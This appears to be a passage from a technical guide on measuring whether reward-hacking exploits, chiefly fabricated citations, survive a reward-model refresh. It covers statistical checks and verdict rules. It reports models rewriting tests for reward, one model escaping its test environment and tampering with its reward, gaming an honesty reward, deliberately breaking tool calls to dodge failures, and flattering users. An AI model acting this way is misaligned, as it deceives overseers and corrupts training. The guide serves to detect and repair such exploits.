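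Ending A needs one more piece of evidence. A gold-preference rate of 44% shows that the refreshed model still tends to score fabricated answers higher, but old labels left in the training data could be the cause. If labelers chose the fabricated answer in 56% of the new labels on exploit pairs, the new labels support the exploit and the verdict is "entrenched". If they chose it in only 30%, the verdict is "reduced but still paid", and more labels from the same people would help.

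Endings B and C have the same exploit-pair results and exploit rate, so a developer who checked only those would conclude that the exploit was removed in both. But the two endings differ in correctness. In ending B, the policy has almost stopped fabricating, yet its answers are no more accurate and evaluators accept more of the wrong ones. Either something else is making wrong answers acceptable, or the remaining errors are harder to spot. The developer should read the wrong answers that evaluators accepted. If many of them cite real papers that don't support the claim, and the refreshed reward model scores such answers higher than honest ones, the policy has replaced one exploit with another.

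### Why a combined score is misleading

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, recommends against combining evidence about AI models in general into one number, although a single number would be convenient for the checks here. It argues for reporting capability, behaviour under attack and what developers disclose as separate layers of evidence.

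In the invented case, a combined score would hide a drop in accuracy. One such score averages the gold-preference rate, the share of answers without the exploit, correctness, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators reject. It is 59 before the refresh, 57 in ending A, 74.5 in ending B and 79 in ending C. By this score, ending B appears to have achieved most of what ending C did, although its answers are slightly less accurate than before the refresh. Two of the four components measure the same known exploit, so removing it counts twice.

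### Overlapping intervals

Uncertainty matters even when the differences look large. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about AI benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Comparing two intervals by eye can lead to the wrong conclusion. In the invented case, an audit of 300 outputs per policy would contain about 147 wrong answers both before the refresh and in ending A. The 95% interval for false acceptance runs from 23.5% to 38.5% before the refresh and from 37.9% to 54.1% after it. These intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the rise runs from 4 to 26 percentage points and excludes zero. Developers should calculate the interval for the difference, because they want to know how much the rate changed.

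The same audit could not establish the rise in ending B, because the nine-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Detecting that rise reliably would take around 440 wrong answers from each policy. The audit is also too small to detect the gain in correctness in ending C. That would take about 1,080 answers per policy, which is realistic with program-verified tasks but expensive if experts have to check the answers.

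It can also be unclear whether a result meets a threshold. A gold-preference rate of 91% on 200 pairs has a confidence interval of about 87% to 95%, so the true rate may be below the suggested 90%. Narrowing the margin to one point would take over 3,000 pairs. It is more practical to allow for this uncertainty in the rule, and to do so beforehand, because relaxing the rule after seeing the result defeats its purpose. For instance, the rule could require an observed rate of at least 90% and an interval whose lower end is above 80%.

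### Many exploits at once

If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, a developer who tests 20 exploits separately at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of seeing at least one false change. A new reward model can therefore easily look as if it has introduced an exploit when it hasn't.

Dividing the significance level by 20 fixes this, but each test then needs about 1.9 times as many outputs. Treating the first round as a search usually requires fewer outputs. The developer then measures only the few exploits that seem to have grown, using fresh outputs. A false alarm has about a 2.5% chance of recurring in the same direction. Fresh outputs are essential for exploits found by reading the highest-scoring answers, since those exploits will be unusually frequent in that sample.

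If a verdict of "removed" requires all 20 exploits to pass, testing more exploits makes a good refresh more likely to fail by chance, but it doesn't make a false "removed" more likely. If each exploit has a 95% chance of passing, all 20 pass only 36% of the time. Here too, the developer can retest the failures, as long as it set the rule for retesting in advance.

### When two checks disagree

The checks often disagree because they measure different things. If the gold-preference rate is high but the policy still fabricates, the behavior may be left over from earlier training, or the pairs may be easier to judge than the policy's own fabrications. Scoring the policy's own answers, as in the retraining test, helps distinguish these explanations. If experts find fewer fabrications but verified correctness hasn't improved, the policy may have switched to a different exploit, or the old one may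 never have appeared in the verifiable tasks.

The opposite conflict, where the reward model fails the exploit pairs but the policy's exploit rate is low, is more dangerous. The low rate may be temporary, as it was in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026). A model in that study could earn reward by solving coding problems or by rewriting the tests. It first tried rewriting the tests, but its own solutions usually failed the new ones. It then switched to honest attempts. When those also earned too little, it went back to rewriting the tests, this time in a way that worked. Measurements taken during the honest phase would have shown a decline in the exploit rate, although the loophole was open throughout. A positive score gap should therefore block a verdict of "removed" even if the policy isn't currently using the exploit.

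Human judgement can conflict with automated results, and the warning can come from either side. Before releasing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI gave more weight to favourable user tests than to its testers' vague unease. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings about training environments as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. A reasonable rule for both cases is that whoever overrules a warning has to record evidence against that warning, and a good average elsewhere doesn't count as such evidence.

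### Prompts that no trusted label covers

The exploit may survive only where nobody can check the answer. Suppose 10% of prompts ask about companies' internal figures, which no public source can confirm. On the other 90%, experts find fabrication in 3% of answers. The overall rate could be anywhere between 2.7% and 12.7%, depending on how often the policy fabricates on the uncheckable prompts. Auditing more of the checkable prompts doesn't narrow that range much.

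Exploit pairs can still help, because the person who writes a fabricated answer knows that it is fabricated. The developer could pair an answer that admits no public figure exists with one that invents a figure and attributes it to an "internal analysis". If the reward model scores the invented figure higher, the exploit still earns reward on these prompts. If it scores the honest answer higher, the developer knows more about the reward model but still doesn't know how often the policy fabricates. The accurate verdict is then "removed" on the prompts that trusted labels cover and "not determined" on the rest.

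### When "not determined" is the right verdict

"Not determined" is the right verdict when the evidence is compatible with two outcomes that would lead to different decisions. Suppose the policy fabricated in 2% of its answers before the exploit spread, and experts find two fabrications in 100 answers by the retrained policy. The 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. This rules out the old rate of 22%, so the developer can report a large reduction. But it doesn't establish that the rate is within 2 points of the original, the suggested standard for removal.

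The verdict should also be "not determined" if a control fails. For example, if a policy retrained against the old reward model doesn't fabricate either, a clean run against the refreshed model gives no information about the refresh, because the test didn't reproduce the problem. Expert review can't support a verdict of "removed" if the experts miss most of the planted fabrications, even if they report few fabrications overall. Checks that still conflict after the developer has looked for the cause can't support that verdict either.

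For decisions about training, developers should treat "not determined" as "not removed", because a mistake may cause harm beyond the original task. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. That model had much more exploitable training than one flawed reward model would provide, but the result is still a reason not to keep training while the answer is unknown. The verdict should state what evidence is missing and what it would take to get it, so that someone can decide whether to collect it.

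### What to do after the verdict

A developer can keep a refresh that removed the exploit, but the verdict holds only for the amount of training tested. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the repaired reward functions mostly held up when researchers trained new policies from scratch. On a simulated glucose-monitoring task, though, performance deteriorated when training ran for substantially more steps than during the repair. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as in the repair. A developer who wants to train a language model for longer should first repeat at least the retraining check.

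If the exploit is entrenched, the developer needs better labels on the affected comparisons. New labels remove the exploit only if the labelers can recognise it, a condition that common advice overlooks. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical handbook, recommends relabelling the current policy's outputs every 2,000 steps and adding them to the reward model's data, and claims that this closes exploits as the policy finds them. It also recommends stopping when reward rises but the policy's win rate against an earlier model stalls. That signal fails if the same evaluators decide which model wins, because their approval, and so the win rate, can keep rising even when the exploit is entrenched.

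The log-odds formula can be used to estimate how many labels to replace. In ending A, labelers chose fabrication in 56% of exploit pairs. Suppose better evaluators, with time to open every source, choose it in 5%. If they relabel a randomly chosen fraction x of the affected comparisons, the share favoring fabrication becomes (56 − 51x)%. They must relabel about 12% of the comparisons to bring that share below half and make the average score gap negative. But a gold-preference rate of 90% requires an average gap of −1.92 if gaps vary as much as in the earlier example. The share then has to fall to about 13%, so they must relabel about 85% of the comparisons. For 1,500 affected comparisons, that is about 1,270 labels. At 25 minutes each, they would take about 530 hours and cost about $16,000.

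The new evaluators should, first of all, accept fewer wrong answers that use the exploit. Changing the format of the evaluators' task is not enough. In an appendix, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a preliminary test in which an AI judge chose between two solutions instead of judging each separately. The policy exploited the judge faster because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness.

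If the policy has replaced the exploit, another refresh may only repeat the cycle. An alternative is to keep the reward model and subtract a penalty for each behaviour as it appears. Baldo and colleagues used

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed flaws in the answer.

An AI proposer added to the list every few steps, and a smaller AI judge checked every answer. In counselling, the average benchmark score late in training was 3.84 with penalties and 3.39 without. Penalties also helped with the retrained reward model. Baldo and colleagues argue that this takes fewer resources than retraining the reward model and restarting the policy, although the judge adds compute throughout the run. The method also depends on a person or model detecting the flaw. Replies that opened with "Okay" kept becoming more common despite the other penalties, until a penalty explicitly covered them.

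A simple program is a better detector when it can check for the exploit. In the number-puzzle testbed by Khalifa and colleagues, cheating always required changing a file, so comparing the file before and after was enough to detect it. True performance recovered and kept improving once they penalised the changes. A program that looks up cited papers could similarly catch invented studies, but not real studies that a policy misrepresents.

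Returning to an earlier policy makes sense when the current one uses the exploit so often that it rarely writes anything else, or when the exploit has spread to other tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint that hadn't learned these behaviours and also changed the training environments. Without the changes to the environments, the policy would probably have learned them again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* similarly combines a rollback with a doubled KL penalty and new negative examples for the reward model.

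The last option is to stop using the reward model for that kind of task, which is reasonable if better evaluators also fail or would cost more than the task is worth. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules and tests wherever possible, because they resist manipulation, and a learned reward model for tasks such as creative writing. *Kimi K2* and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also kept learned judgements for some qualities. DeepSeek-R1's developers trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs and another for safety on 106,000 prompts with labelled responses.

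A reward model's results on existing data may not show which tasks to drop. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, one preference dataset had the widest average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. Yet the reward model struggled to consistently score the policy's own answers to that dataset's complex prompts.

Dropping a reward signal also doesn't erase what the policy has already learned. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured mentions of goblins, retired the Nerdy personality and filtered the training data. But by then the mentions had grown at nearly the same relative rate without the Nerdy prompt as with it, even though the reward had applied only with the prompt. The fix came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI gave Codex, its coding product, an instruction to suppress the mentions.

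### How laboratories describe these decisions

Published accounts describe what companies did after finding an exploit in much more detail than how they decided it was gone. Anthropic describes its process most fully. In April 2026, it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for exploits, broken tasks or misconfiguration. Each repaired environment needed a new certification before it could return to training, but Anthropic doesn't publish the criteria. After finding that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags, it began tightening the rules for dismissing them.

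The coding company Cursor makes such decisions much faster. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor trains its model Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Each version must first pass a set of evaluations without significant regressions. Composer learned two exploits. It made deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it would probably fail, because the training process discarded examples with broken calls. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of responses containing edits was falling, and changed the reward function.

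Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are less likely to succeed with real users than on a simulated benchmark. This is plausible for broken code, which users soon notice, but less convincing for exploits that users like, a problem OpenAI found with thumbs-up ratings.

OpenAI has described two cases in which its evaluations failed, and in both it paused or reversed deployment, though neither was a reward model refresh. Restoring the earlier GPT-4o took about 24 hours. Before that incident, OpenAI had used evaluations of problems such as hallucination mostly to track progress, not to block launches. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later case in which internal users saw failures that the existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, and then restored limited access.

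Continuous monitoring at this scale takes a lot of compute. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI estimates that monitoring training and evaluations with tools adds 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models.

The accounts of GPT-4o, the goblins, Composer and Anthropic's environments don't give an exploit rate below which the company considers a problem solved, or report gold-preference rates or false acceptance rates before and after a fix. Outside readers can see that the companies changed a reward or restored an earlier model, but they can't check whether the change would meet the standard for "removed" used here.
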